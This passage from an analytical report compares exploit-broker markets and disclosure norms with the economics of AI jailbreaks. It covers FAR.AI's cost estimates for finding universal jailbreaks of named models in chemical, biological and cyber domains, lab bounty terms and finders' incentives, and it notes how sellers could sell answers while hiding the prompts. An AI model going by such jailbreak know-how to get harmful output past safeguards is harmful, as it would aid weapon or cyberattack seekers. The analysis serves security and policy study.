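Instalments that stop when the vendor patches the flaw would have the same effect. Suppose a broker offers $90,000 in three equal payments, one on delivery and the others one and two years later. In RAND's data, an exploit had about a 79% chance of staying secret for a year and 71% for two. The offer is worth $30,000 × (1 + 0.79 + 0.71), or $75,000, on average. A finder who tips off the vendor after the first payment gives up $45,000 in expected income, so the finder does better by saying nothing unless the vendor's bounty is larger.

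Exploit brokers sometimes break their agreements with sellers. One research team told Ablon and Bogart that brokers had resold its exploits to several buyers, and that one broker had shared an exploit with the broker's own partners. Developers with the right contacts had come to prefer selling directly to the final customer, and a former broker said there was "no money or future in being a broker."

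### How long a secret lasts

An exclusive exploit loses its value if other people soon find the same flaw. To estimate how often that happens, Ablon and Bogart obtained data on more than 200 exploits that a single private group developed between 2002 and 2016. The average life expectancy of an exploit was 6.9 years from the discovery of the flaw. A quarter lasted less than about 18 months, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. Outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7% of the flaws in the stockpile in a typical year, and under 1% in a typical 90-day period.

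These numbers help explain why governments pay for exclusivity. They also mean the vendor's customers may stay exposed for years after a sale. But the study could count only flaws that became public, so it would miss cases where a rival government found the same flaw and also kept it secret.

Flaws that the group bought from outsiders may not have lasted as long. Of the nine it bought, seven became public, after an average of less than a year and a half. The sample is small, and the average leaves out the two that did not become public. The data also end in 2016, long before AI tools could find flaws in large numbers, so rediscovery is probably faster now.

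### Price lists and publicity

Zerodium, founded in 2015, was the first broker to publish a full price list. By September 2019 it was offering up to $2.5 million for a complete attack on an Android phone that required no action by the victim (The Hacker News, *Exploit Reseller Offering Up To $2.5 Million For Android Zero-Days*, 2019). An encyclopaedia entry copied by PrivacyTools lists the company as defunct since 2025. ForkLog attributes its decline to richer competitors and to faster updates from Apple and Google, which shortened the useful life of exploits and made them riskier to hold.

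One of those competitors, Crowdfense, is based in the United Arab Emirates. TrendAI's *How State-Sponsored Actors Exploit Your Perimeter* includes it in a survey of price lists that were public in early 2026, and puts the total budget of Crowdfense's 2024 buying programme at $30 million. The survey also includes Nvwa, a Chinese programme whose website has closed. In March 2025, the Russian broker Operation Zero offered up to $4 million for a complete attack on the messaging service Telegram, and the US government sanctioned it in February 2026, according to SecurityWeek. The sanctions make it risky to do business with Operation Zero, but it may still be buying.

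A published price is also an advertisement. The broker pays nothing until someone delivers a suitable exploit, and a high enough price gets news coverage, as the Telegram offer did. People in the trade told Ablon and Bogart that developers and brokers commonly exaggerated their prices to anyone who might print them, to influence the market. Exploits rarely reached $1 million. One firm said it charged three to five times Zerodium's list prices, but it had the same reason to exaggerate. Like the maximum reward in a bug bounty, the top price on a broker's list is a poor guide to what most finders receive.

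### Sales confirmed in court

The prosecution of Peter Williams is rare confirmation that a broker with a public price list did buy exploits. Williams was general manager of Trenchant, a unit of the US defence contractor L3Harris that develops hacking tools for the US and allied governments. In October 2025 he pleaded guilty to selling eight exploit components to the broker, Operation Zero (Uren, 2025, *Peter Williams, Ex-ASD, Pleads Guilty to Selling Eight Exploits to Russia*). Operation Zero says it resells exploits to buyers outside NATO, including the Russian government. According to CyberScoop, Williams was charged with theft of trade secrets because the tools belonged to his employer. In February 2026 a judge sentenced him to seven years and three months in prison.

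Accounts of the price differ. Infosecurity Magazine's *Former Defense Contractor Boss Gets 7+ Years for Selling Zero Days* quotes a statement that puts it at "up to $4m in cryptocurrency". Franceschi-Bicchierai (2026), in *Inside the story of the US defense contractor who leaked hacking tools*, reports that Williams was paid $1.3 million between 2022 and 2025, the same amount he had to forfeit. The larger figure may include money that Operation Zero had promised but not yet paid. If he received $1.3 million for eight items, the average was about $160,000, within the range that Ablon and Bogart reported and far below the most publicized prices. However, some of the items were only parts of exploits and may have been worth less than complete ones.

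Trenchant estimated its loss at $35 million, according to ClearanceJobs, which also reports that it remains unclear whether Operation Zero knew who Williams was. The case shows that exclusivity gives a buyer little protection. Trenchant's customers were paying for tools that only they were supposed to have, and a senior manager resold them for about three years.

### Why a jailbreak is harder to sell

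A government can use a software exploit for years without the vendor seeing it, because the attack takes place on the victim's device. A jailbreak of a closed model works only on the lab's own servers, so the lab can monitor every test, demonstration and use. A buyer who uses the jailbreak may therefore alert the lab to it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that labs can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it.

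How long an attack keeps working could have a large effect on its price. Suppose a customer would pay $10,000 for each month that an attack works. An exploit that lasts 6.9 years would be worth about $830,000 to that customer, without discounting later months. If we assume that the lab has a 50% chance of blocking a jailbreak each month, the jailbreak would last two months on average and be worth $20,000. No study comparable to RAND's work on exploits has measured how long jailbreaks survive or how often people rediscover them.

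Sellers would not face this problem with open-weight models, but those are much easier to break, so buyers have little reason to pay a broker for jailbreaks they could easily make themselves. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on testing by UK AISI, Davies estimated that closed systems took about 15 times as much effort to break.

Proving that a jailbreak works is easier in one respect, because the buyer can choose a forbidden question and the seller can return the answer without revealing the prompt. However, the buyer would need a way to verify which model produced the answer, since the seller could have used a weaker model without safeguards. The demonstration might also alert the lab.

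### What it costs to make one

A buyer who can make a jailbreak cheaply will not pay much for someone else's. FAR.AI's AI Security Leaderboard, the source of the July 2026 comparison of random and expert combinations, estimates that cost. Timm and colleagues collected 67 techniques, mostly from research papers, code repositories and online forums. They adapted most of the techniques because labs tend to block widely shared prompts, but the underlying ideas often still work.

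The full test consisted of 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five fields. To save money, FAR.AI first tried each combination on eight requests per field and continued only in fields where at least four succeeded. It then tried the combination on 24 new requests from the field and, if at least half succeeded, on all 72. At least 75% of those had to succeed to meet FAR.AI's threshold for a universal jailbreak.

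AI graders decided whether each answer complied with the request, stayed on the subject and contained enough of the harmful detail. In a sample of 600 answers, they agreed with human reviewers 89% of the time. They wrongly counted 2.3% of failed attempts as successes and missed about 24% of successful ones, so the number of jailbreaks is more likely to be too low than too high. The graders did not check whether the answers were accurate or would have helped an attacker.

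FAR.AI calculated the cost in two ways. The headline figure is the average cost of each universal jailbreak found by random search. But an attacker needs only one, and a large number of successes may be minor variations on the same idea. The second calculation therefore estimates the cost of finding a first jailbreak in a particular field. Roughly,

cost = price per attempt × combinations tried × attempts per combination,

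with an adjustment for near-duplicates. The table gives both figures.

| Model | Average cost per universal jailbreak | First one: chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 | $102 | None found | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $278 | $307 | None found | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | None found | None found | None found | None found | None found | None found |
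| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found | None found | None found | None found | None found | None found |

Where FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak, it calculated a minimum cost of finding one instead. If 1,000 random attempts all fail, we can be 95% confident that the true success rate is below about three in 1,000. On this reasoning, an attacker using FAR.AI's method would have to spend at least $14,200 to find a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, if one exists. The same minimum applies to biology on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. This shared figure reflects the limits of the search and does not show that all these defences are equally strong.

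Other methods might cost less. FAR.AI also found no universal jailbreak in the earlier GPT-5.5, although UK AISI had found one in April. OpenAI may have strengthened the model's safeguards in between, or UK AISI may have used a kind of attack that FAR.AI did not.

FAR.AI, although a non-profit, overstated its findings in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which states that $58 was enough to develop an attack on Grok 4.5 "that pulled harmful information across every domain we tested". In the technical results, $58 is the average cost of a jailbreak that is universal in at least one field, and FAR.AI found none that was universal in biology. The announcement's figure of $24 for cyber requests also appears to be an average, since the estimated cost of finding a first cyber jailbreak is $206.

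The announcement presents the costs as a measure of difficulty, not as market prices. They assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools and exclude the labour of building them. Even so, an attacker with similar tools would be unlikely to pay a broker tens of thousands of dollars for a universal jailbreak of Grok 4.5.

### What could make jailbreaks worth trading

Strong safeguards could make jailbreaks scarce enough to sell. Davies reported that the time needed to break some models had risen from ten minutes to seven hours in six months, though UK AISI still succeeded against every system it tested. If that time keeps rising, fewer people will be able to find jailbreaks, and those who can will be able to charge more.

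The price would also depend on how much the jailbreak lets a buyer do that other models do not already allow. Someone who wants a dangerous answer that Grok 4.5 can provide does not need to jailbreak Claude Fable 5. Demand would therefore be greatest where a leading model has both unusual abilities and strong safeguards, which may be true of advanced hacking.

Some techniques also work on more than one model. Timm and colleagues found several that raised success rates on both Grok and Gemini in all the fields tested, and others that helped only in certain cases. FAR.AI's expert had not tailored the combinations to any one model. A technique that transfers gives the seller more potential customers and may still work after a lab blocks one version of it. But the seller would find it hard to offer exclusivity while selling the technique widely, and each additional user would increase the chance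 that a lab notices it.

### An open buyer and the missing evidence

Jailbreaks have at least one open buyer besides the labs. 0DIN, Mozilla's bounty programme for AI flaws, pays finders for jailbreaks that affect other companies' models. Its *Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF)* sets standard tests that a submission must pass, and its severity score rises with the number of models and companies affected. A jailbreak must also work on at least one model other than Grok, Mistral's models or Cohere's Command R, because 0DIN considers these too prone to breaking content rules. This fits FAR.AI's evidence that Grok jailbreaks are easy to find.

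0DIN is more like an older kind of buyer than like Zerodium. The Zero Day Initiative, a programme that buys software flaws for defensive use, bought 82 in 2006 and disclosed 57, according to Miller. The security company that owned it at the time made most of its money from other business. 0DIN likewise has a security scanner to promote, so it can benefit from a jailbreak without selling it to an attacker.

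There is no evidence of a secret broker market in jailbreaks, and there are no reliable figures for underground sales. There seems to be no confirmed case of a broker buying a jailbreak on exclusive terms and reselling it to a government, and no court case like Williams's. Criminals may well sell jailbreaks to one another, but free ones circulate on public forums, and an advertisement would not prove that anyone had paid or that the jailbreak worked.

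A secret trade in jailbreaks could exist without leaving much public evidence. Much of what outsiders know about exploit prices comes from leaks, interviews and the occasional prosecution. If jailbreaks become valuable enough to trade, a seller may prefer to keep the prompt secret and charge for the answers it produces. The seller then wouldn't have to trust each customer with the prompt, though the lab could still detect the seller's requests.

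## What decides when a software flaw becomes public?

A finder who sells a flaw to an exploit broker agrees to keep it secret for as long as possible. If the finder reports it to the vendor instead, they still have to settle when to make it public. Publishing the flaw lets users protect themselves and earns the finder credit, but it also helps attackers find it. Vendors and finders have argued for more than thirty years about who should choose the date.

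### From secrecy to coordinated disclosure

In November 1988 a self-copying program written by a graduate student, Robert Morris, spread across the early internet and disabled thousands of computers. The US Defense Department responded by funding an emergency centre, now called CERT/CC, at Carnegie Mellon University. People who found flaws could report them to the centre, which passed the reports to the affected vendors and published advisories once fixes existed. In its early years the centre gave vendors no deadline, so a vendor that ignored a report could leave its customers exposed indefinitely.

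Some finders lost patience and published everything they knew, often including attack code, on mailing lists such as Bugtraq, which opened in 1993. Supporters of this practice, known as full disclosure, argued that attackers often knew about the flaws already and that vendors fixed them only when embarrassed. Vendors replied that most attackers would never have found the flaws on their own. In 2001 a Microsoft security manager, Scott Culp, called the practice "information anarchy".

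Under coordinated disclosure, which Barton-Cooper and Gleave call a "hard-won compromise", the finder tells the vendor first and publishes after a fix or an agreed deadline. CERT/CC adopted a version of this in 2000, when it began publishing flaws 45 days after the first report, whether or not the vendor had a patch, except in unusual circumstances. A vendor can accept the principle and still argue that publication should always wait for its patch.

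### Project Zero's 90 days

Google founded Project Zero in 2014 to search for flaws in widely used software, including its competitors' products. The team gave vendors 90 days to fix a flaw before it published the details. In January 2015 it published a Windows flaw two days before Microsoft was due to release the fix, although Microsoft had asked it to wait. Microsoft (2015) responded that researchers and software companies should "come together and not stand divided" over disclosure. The next month Google added a 14-day grace period for vendors that had already scheduled a patch, according to MacRumors' *Google Relaxes Project Zero Bug Disclosure Policy* (2015).

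Later changes mostly concerned what happens after a patch. From January 2020, Project Zero waited the full 90 days by default before publishing a flaw, even if the vendor fixed it sooner. By then vendors were fixing 97.7% of its reported flaws within the deadline, according to Security Magazine's *Google announces Project Zero's full 90 day disclosure policy*. Vendors can therefore usually meet a 90-day deadline, but the figure doesn't measure how long they would have taken without one.

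Under the 2020 rule, a vendor that released a patch on day 85 left its customers five days to install it before the details came out. Willis (2021) then announced that Project Zero would withhold technical details for 30 days after a timely patch. The details of a flaw patched on day 85 now appear on day 115, but if there is no patch by day 90, they appear then. Under Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy*, vendors have only seven days to patch a flaw that attackers are already using.

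Google has made exceptions. Project Zero reported the processor flaws later named Meltdown and Spectre in June 2017, and the companies involved agreed to publish on 9 January 2018. They kept the flaws secret for about seven months but had to publish six days early because outsiders had worked out much of the story from changes to Linux.

In July 2025, Google's Project Zero team began a trial in which it names the affected product and its vendor within about a week of reporting a flaw, but still publishes the technical details later (Willis, 2025). The early notice is meant to help companies that build on other people's software and have to pass the fixes on to their own customers. In *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (Schneier on Security, 2025), the security writer Bruce Schneier had "mixed feelings" about the change. An early notice puts pressure on the vendor, but attackers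 also learn which product to examine, and Google competes with many of the companies it names.

### Why a deadline can help, and when it does harm

The economists Arora, Telang and Xu modelled the choice of a deadline in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*. A vendor pays the full cost of producing a patch quickly, but its customers bear most of the losses from attacks. Left alone, it therefore tends to patch later than would be best for everyone. In simplified form, the vendor chooses a release date that minimises

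cost of the patch + (vendor's share of losses × losses from attacks),

whereas society would want to minimise the cost of the patch plus all the losses. A deadline narrows the gap because attacks become more damaging after publication, which makes further delay expensive for the vendor too.

In a hypothetical example, a patch costs $32.4 million divided by the number of days the vendor takes to produce it, so a 90-day patch costs $360,000 and a 30-day patch costs $1.08 million. Until the flaw is patched, attacks cause losses of $10,000 a day while it is secret and $100,000 a day once it is public. The vendor bears a tenth of these losses, mainly through lost sales.

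| Deadline | Vendor patches on | Cost of patch | Losses from attacks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Day 180 | $0.18 million | $1.80 million | $1.98 million |
| 90 days | Day 90 | $0.36 million | $0.90 million | $1.26 million |
| 30 days | Day 57 | $0.57 million | $2.99 million | $3.56 million |

The 90-day deadline halves the wait and cuts the total cost by about a third. The 30-day deadline is worse than no deadline, because rushing would cost the vendor more than its share of the extra losses. The vendor misses the deadline, and its customers spend 27 days exposed to attackers who have read the details. The best deadline depends on how quickly a vendor can produce a patch and how much of its customers' losses it bears.

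There is good evidence that publication speeds up patching. In a 2010 study, Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang analyzed vendors' patch releases using records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, the company that ran Bugtraq. They found that disclosure made a vendor that had not yet patched a flaw nearly two and a half times as likely to do so at any given moment. For example, a vendor with a 1% chance of releasing a patch each day would take 69 days to reach an even chance of having patched. At 2.5% a day, it would take 27 days. They also found that vendors responded faster to severe flaws, and that open-source vendors were quicker than closed-source ones.

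Attackers respond to patches as well as to publication. In *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) found that patched flaws attracted more attacks on average than flaws that were secret or public but unpatched. When a vendor patched an unpublished flaw, attacks spiked and then gradually declined, probably because attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what changed. If so, withholding the technical details for 30 days only partly protects users who are slow to install the patch.

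*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compared flaws that their finders published in full with flaws released through more limited channels. Full disclosure led to earlier attacks and spread them to more of the potential targets, but did not change the total number of attacks. Earlier attacks are still likely to do more harm because fewer users have had time to install a patch. The effect of full disclosure was stronger when many flaws came out at once, perhaps because defenders were already overstretched.

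That last result matters more now that AI finds flaws in large numbers. CPO Magazine reports that critics consider a 90-day wait outdated when a model like Claude Mythos might find hundreds of bugs in minutes. RAND's older data suggested that waiting 90 days added little risk, because outsiders rarely disclosed the same flaw in that time. If attackers with AI tools now find the same flaws much sooner, the case for shorter deadlines is stronger. But a shorter deadline helps only if vendors can produce patches faster and customers can install them.

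### Conferences, credit and logos

Finders also care about having an audience. In 2008 Dan Kaminsky found a serious flaw in the domain name system, which translates web addresses into the numbers that computers use. Vendors released patches together on 8 July, and Kaminsky asked other researchers not to speculate until he could explain the flaw at the Black Hat conference in August. The delay would have given network operators about a month to install the patches, and Kaminsky a full hall for his explanation. The secret lasted only 13 days, until another researcher published a good guess and a security firm that knew the details accidentally confirmed it.

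Competition for credit can also shorten the wait before a flaw becomes public for good reasons. A Google engineer and the Finnish company Codenomicon independently found the same flaw in OpenSSL, software that encrypts much of the web's traffic. When the OpenSSL project learned in April 2014 that two teams had found it, the project released the fix that day because others might also know about the flaw. Codenomicon had given the flaw a name, Heartbleed, along with a website and a bleeding-heart logo. The publicity probably helped to get servers patched, and it made the little-known company famous.

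Other finders used the same method for less serious flaws. In March 2016 the German company SerNet announced a flaw called Badlock, with its own logo, three weeks before the patches were ready. The notice let administrators plan for the date, but it also gave attackers a rough idea of where to look. When the details were published, many specialists thought the flaw deserved a patch but not the publicity campaign. Readers can infer almost nothing about a flaw's severity from its name and logo, which only show how much effort went into publicity.

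### Betting on a fall in the share price

A finder can also make money from the announcement by selling a company's shares short. A short seller borrows shares, sells them and hopes to buy them back at a lower price. Someone who sold a million borrowed shares at $80 would make about $4 million, before costs, if the price fell 5%. The profit depends on the news surprising investors, so telling the vendor first could ruin the trade.

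MedSec, a small security company, used this approach against St. Jude Medical, a maker of pacemakers and implanted defibrillators. It took its findings to Muddy Waters, an investment firm known for short selling, and agreed to a payment that depended partly on the profits from shorting St. Jude's stock. In a report published on 25 August 2016, Muddy Waters claimed that attackers could make the implants malfunction or drain their batteries, and predicted that St. Jude could lose close to half its revenue for about two years while it fixed the problems. Muddy Waters left out the technical details needed to repeat the attacks. St. Jude had no advance notice, and its shares fell by about 5% that day. MedSec argued that St. Jude had neglected security for years and would have suppressed a private report.

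Later checks supported part of the report. Within a week, University of Michigan researchers showed that error messages presented as signs of a crash could also appear when a device was not connected to a heart. St. Jude sued for defamation. Bishop Fox, a security firm hired for Muddy Waters' defence, then backed the main security claims. In January 2017 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) confirmed that an attacker could use flaws in St. Jude's home transmitter to drain an implant's battery or deliver inappropriate shocks. The FDA knew of no harm to patients and advised them to keep using the transmitter with its new patch. That August it approved a software update for about 465,000 pacemakers in the United States. The predicted collapse in St. Jude's revenue never came, and Abbott completed its $25 billion purchase of the company in January 2017.

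CTS Labs, an Israeli start-up, gave the chip maker AMD less than 24 hours' notice before announcing 13 flaws in AMD processors on 13 March 2018. It had prepared a website, videos and names for the flaws, such as Ryzenfall and Masterkey. CTS Labs stated in a disclaimer that it might have an economic interest in the share prices of companies it reported on. The same day Viceroy Research, a short seller, published a report that called AMD's shares worthless and predicted the company's bankruptcy. Viceroy said it had received the findings from an anonymous source. There is no public proof that CTS Labs itself profited from trading.

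Before the announcement, CTS Labs had paid another security firm, Trail of Bits, to check its work. Trail of Bits confirmed that the flaws existed and that the attack code worked, but saw no immediate risk for most users. About a week after the announcement, AMD also confirmed the flaws and promised fixes. To use them, an attacker needed administrator access, which already gives extensive control of a computer, though the flaws could have helped an intruder hide there. AMD's share price hardly moved. In both cases the technical findings largely held up, and the exaggeration concerned their consequences for customers and investors.

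CTS Labs defended the short notice by arguing that the public should learn at once that a flaw exists, while the technical details stay private. Project Zero's 2025 trial is similar, but its notices give only the product, the vendor and the dates, with no claim about severity, and the vendor still gets 90 days to prepare a patch.

### A researcher's dispute with Microsoft

A grievance can lead a researcher to publish a flaw before the disclosure deadline and forgo payment for it. In April 2026 a researcher using the name Nightmare Eclipse began publishing unpatched Windows flaws with working attack code, and had published six by late May, according to The Record's *Microsoft calls zero-day releases 'never justifiable' as researcher threatens to drop more*. Most let an attacker with limited access to a computer gain greater control of it. The researcher accused Microsoft of withholding bounty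 payments, deleting an account used to report flaws and removing credit from an advisory, and wrote, "I could have made some insane cash selling this". The Record could not verify the complaints.

Kovacs (2026) reported in *Nightmare Eclipse Drops New Microsoft Defender Exploit After Revealing Identity* that the researcher came forward in September as Abdelhamid Naceri, a former employee of Microsoft Germany. Burnel (2026), in *Windows Zero-Days*, relays Naceri's account of a dismissal and a lawsuit.

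Microsoft's *A shared responsibility* (2026) says that nobody shared the details with the company before publication and that such releases are "never justifiable". By then, attackers had used the three flaws published in April in real intrusions. The statement also mentions Microsoft's Digital Crimes Unit, which brings cases against attackers and "those that enable their criminal activity". Many researchers took the mention as a threat. On 1 June Microsoft said it did not intend to pursue people for conducting or publishing security research, according to SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Tries to Calm Legal Threat Fears After Zero-Day Disclosure Backlash*. Nightmare Eclipse suggested that Microsoft had already taken legal action.

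Katie Moussouris, who created Microsoft's first bug bounty, objected to the company's use of the word "responsible", which implies that anyone who publishes differently is irresponsible. Microsoft had replaced "responsible disclosure" with "coordinated" in 2010. Moussouris did not endorse the releases but thought silence "far worse", and said vendors' threats encourage it. Other finders have also complained about Microsoft. In 2024, the Zero Day Initiative said the company had patched, without acknowledgement, a flaw the initiative had reported. Such complaints make Naceri's complaints more plausible but do not confirm them.

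The researcher published a seventh flaw hours after Microsoft's June update, which contained a record of about 200 fixes, according to Constantin's *The researcher Microsoft threatened just dropped a seventh Windows zero-day* (2026). Microsoft normally issues security updates once a month, so a flaw published just after one can stay unpatched for weeks unless the company releases a fix early. The June update apparently fixed two of the researcher's earlier flaws, according to Krebs on Security's *A Record Breaking Patch Tuesday for June 2026* (2026).

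By September the researcher was also publishing attacks on products from CrowdStrike, Nvidia and Avast (Arghire, 2026, *Nightmare Eclipse Drops CrowdStrike, Nvidia, Avast Zero-Day Exploits*). A dispute with Microsoft doesn't readily explain those attacks. Attention may have become part of the motive. The security company Barracuda, in *Nightmare-Eclipse* (2026), thought the researcher had chosen names such as RedSun and YellowKey partly to be memorable. Another Windows exploit followed in November (Arghire, 2026, *Nightmare Eclipse Drops Windows Zero-Day Exploit 'SignDrop'*).

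### When a bounty buys silence

Coordinated disclosure assumes that the finder is eventually free to publish. Many private bug bounties remove that right by requiring the finder to sign an NDA, which may last indefinitely and let the company decide whether anyone else learns of the flaw. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say such NDAs have eroded the older norm of a limited embargo, under which finders could still warn other affected parties privately. They quote Moussouris, who asks why finders would accept such terms "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them" if the company might not even pay.

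Jonathan Leitschuh faced this choice in 2019, after finding that a website could switch on the cameras of Mac users who had installed the video-calling software Zoom. He declined a place in Zoom's private bounty programme because its terms would have stopped him from publishing even after a fix. He went public in July, a little over 90 days after reporting the flaw to Zoom. Zoom at first defended the hidden web server that made the attack possible, then removed it within about a day. It would have had much less reason to act quickly if Leitschuh had accepted the bounty terms.

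Zoom replied publicly that it had offered to pay Leitschuh and that he had refused because of the non-disclosure terms. Companies that use such terms generally argue that the terms protect customers while a flaw is unfixed, and that a private programme lets a company start with a few trusted finders before inviting everyone. Finders who dislike the terms can usually report without payment. These are fair reasons for an embargo and for keeping some technical details private for longer, but weaker reasons for forbidding a finder ever to mention a flaw that the company has fixed.

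Uber abused its bug bounty program in 2016 to hide a data breach. Two hackers had downloaded data on about 57 million of its users and drivers and demanded money. Uber paid them $100,000 through the program and had them sign NDAs falsely stating that they had taken no data. This was nothing like an ordinary bounty, but the payment and NDAs helped keep the breach from regulators and the public for about a year. In 2022, a jury convicted Uber's former security chief, Joe Sullivan, of obstructing a federal investigation and concealing a crime.

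An NDA can also remove a vendor's incentive to patch sooner. In the hypothetical example above, the vendor released its patch on day 90 only because the flaw would otherwise have become public. If it could pay the finder to stay silent permanently, it would go back to waiting until day 180, and it would save money as long as the payment was less than $90,000. Its customers would then lose twice as much to attacks. AI labs have included similar NDAs in some of their own bounty programmes.

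## What do AI labs pay for jailbreaks, and on what terms?

OpenAI and Anthropic both pay outsiders for universal jailbreaks and require them to sign an NDA first. OpenAI offers $50,000, and Anthropic up to $35,000, for a technique that gets a model to answer a fixed list of dangerous biology questions. Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) pay for other kinds of flaws but not jailbreaks.

AI labs were slow to pay for jailbreaks. When OpenAI opened a security bounty in 2023, it asked finders to leave out model safety issues because they were "not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed", according to TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*. By August 2024, Anthropic was already rewarding some reports of safety flaws in a chatbot's answers through an invitation-only programme. Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws*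 (2024) was therefore not quite right to report that no tech company had a formal process for paying independent researchers who found such flaws. A year later, Anthropic was still the only one of seven labs with a bounty for universal jailbreaks in a comparison by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology.

### Current programmes

The Google, Meta and SpaceXAI terms in the table come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which used evidence up to 3 June. SpaceXAI last updated its terms in 2025, and Microsoft's figure is also from 2025.

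| Programme | In scope | Top reward | Who may enter | NDA | Who grades | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Bio Bounty | Universal jailbreaks that beat a set biology challenge | $50,000 | Accepted applicants | Yes | OpenAI | Forbidden by the NDA |
| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty | Hijacked agents and other abuse, but not jailbreaks | $7,500 | Anyone | None announced | OpenAI | No terms announced |
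| OpenAI security bounty | Software flaws | $172,000 with bonuses | Anyone | None announced | OpenAI | Coordinated with OpenAI |
| Anthropic model safety bounty | Universal jailbreaks on harmful biology questions | $35,000 | Selected finders | Yes | Anthropic | Only the programme's existence and the finder's part in it |
| Anthropic cyber jailbreak programme | Cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 | None announced | Security researchers | None announced | Anthropic | No terms announced |
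| Google AI bounty | Harmful actions by AI products, data theft and similar flaws, but not jailbreaks | $20,000, adjusted for report quality | Anyone not under sanctions | No | Google | Finder chooses the date but should give notice |
| Microsoft AI bounties | Security flaws in AI products | $30,000 (2025) | Anyone | No | Microsoft | After a fix |
| Meta AI bounty | Privacy and security flaws, such as extracting training data | $30,000 | Anyone | No | Meta | After a reasonable time to investigate |
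| SpaceXAI bounty | Software flaws, but not model behaviour | $20,000 | Anyone | No | SpaceXAI's expert panel | After the report is closed |

In every programme, the company that would pay for a finding also decides whether it qualifies. The Future of Life Institute found no public bounty of any kind at DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud or Mistral. In its summary, the institute praises Meta for bounties that "cover catastrophic risk factors", but in its detailed entry it describes Meta's AI bounty as covering only privacy and security.

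The largest rewards are for breaking into software. OpenAI raised its top security bounty from $20,000 to $100,000 in March 2025, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Offering $100K Bounties for Critical Vulnerabilities*. Since November 2026 the maximum has been $172,000, for an exceptional finding that earns every bonus, including those for a high-quality report and for loyalty to the programme. An ordinary critical flaw in ChatGPT earns a base reward of up to $30,000, as Pogorelec reported. A universal biology jailbreak therefore earns more than most critical software flaws but less than a third of the maximum. Meta pays up to $300,000 for a flaw that lets an attacker run code on someone's phone, ten times its limit for AI flaws.

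Labs do not explain these differences. One possible reason is that a break-in harms a lab's own customers, who may leave or sue, while the victims of a weapon built with a model's help would mostly be strangers. Like the software vendors in the economic model of disclosure deadlines, a lab that bears only part of the losses has too little reason to pay to prevent them.

OpenAI's NDA for the biology challenge covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications. The published terms make no exception for techniques that also work on another lab's model, so a participant who finds one may be unable to warn that lab. The terms also give no end date for the secrecy.

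Anthropic offers better terms to people who find ordinary software flaws. In its May 2026 security policy, it supports their right to publish and promises never to stop them from reporting similar flaws to other companies. But they must wait for Anthropic's written confirmation before telling anyone the flaw exists, and the policy sets no deadline for giving it. Anthropic also offers a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against people who test in good faith within its rules. However, the policy puts jailbreaks out of scope and asks people to report them by email instead, so the safe harbour may not protect people who look for them.

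### Winning OpenAI's biology challenge

OpenAI ran private campaigns for biology jailbreaks of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 before launching one for GPT-5.5 in April 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) required a winner to write a single prompt that, from a clean chat, got the model to answer all five of OpenAI's biology questions without triggering its moderation checks for misuse. The clean-chat rule prevented finders from first weakening the model's refusals through a long conversation. Only GPT-5.5 in the desktop version of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, was in scope.

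Meeting all of these conditions is much harder than meeting any one of them. If a prompt has an 80% chance of getting an answer to each of the five questions, and the results are independent, it would get all five answers in only 0.8⁵, or about 33%, of attempts. In practice the results are probably not independent, since a prompt that gets past the safeguards four times is likely to do so a fifth time, but a technique that works unevenly is still less likely to get all five answers than to get one.

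A jailbreak that doesn't win a bounty can therefore still be dangerous. An attacker might need an answer to only one question, and could try any number of prompts in a conversation of any length. The moderation condition is easier to justify, because a real attacker who triggers the checks may lose their account before learning much.

In July OpenAI (2026) doubled the reward to $50,000, made the challenge an ongoing private programme and extended it to GPT-5.6. It did not say whether anyone had won the original $25,000. The findings are under an NDA, so outsiders cannot tell whether a successful jailbreak or the lack of one led OpenAI to raise the reward.

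### What a prize for the first success does

Under the April rules, OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first participant to clear all five questions and could give smaller awards for partial success. The July announcement omits the first-winner restriction but does not commit OpenAI to paying every winner. Paying only the first winner keeps the lab's costs predictable and avoids disputes over whether two jailbreaks are really the same.

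The disadvantage is that each finder has less reason to work hard. If OpenAI accepts 20 equally skilled people and there is a 40% chance that at least one will succeed, each can expect to earn 0.4 × $25,000 ÷ 20, or $500. That would justify about 12 hours of work for someone who values their time at $40 an hour. Doubling the prize would justify about 25 hours. Admitting more people adds to the total effort but lowers what each can expect to earn.

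Finders also have a reason not to help one another. If one finder's technique clears three questions and another's clears the remaining two, they might win together, but whoever describes their technique first risks giving the other the whole prize. They could form a team if the rules allow it, but each would first need to know that the other had something worth combining.

Partial finds are the most serious problem. A finder whose prompt answers four questions might hope to solve the fifth within a few weeks. Reporting the partial find immediately would bring an uncertain award and could lead OpenAI to block the technique. If the finder thinks there is a 20% chance of completing the jailbreak before anyone else, keeping quiet is worth $5,000 on average at the April price. They would report the partial find only if they expected a larger award for it. While they kept quiet, OpenAI would not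 know about a weakness it could be fixing.

Anthropic's current bounty pays up to $35,000 for each novel universal jailbreak, so someone who finds a second one using a different technique can still earn a reward. This encourages people to keep looking after the first success, but Anthropic has to decide how different a technique must be to count as novel.

### Anthropic's classifier tests

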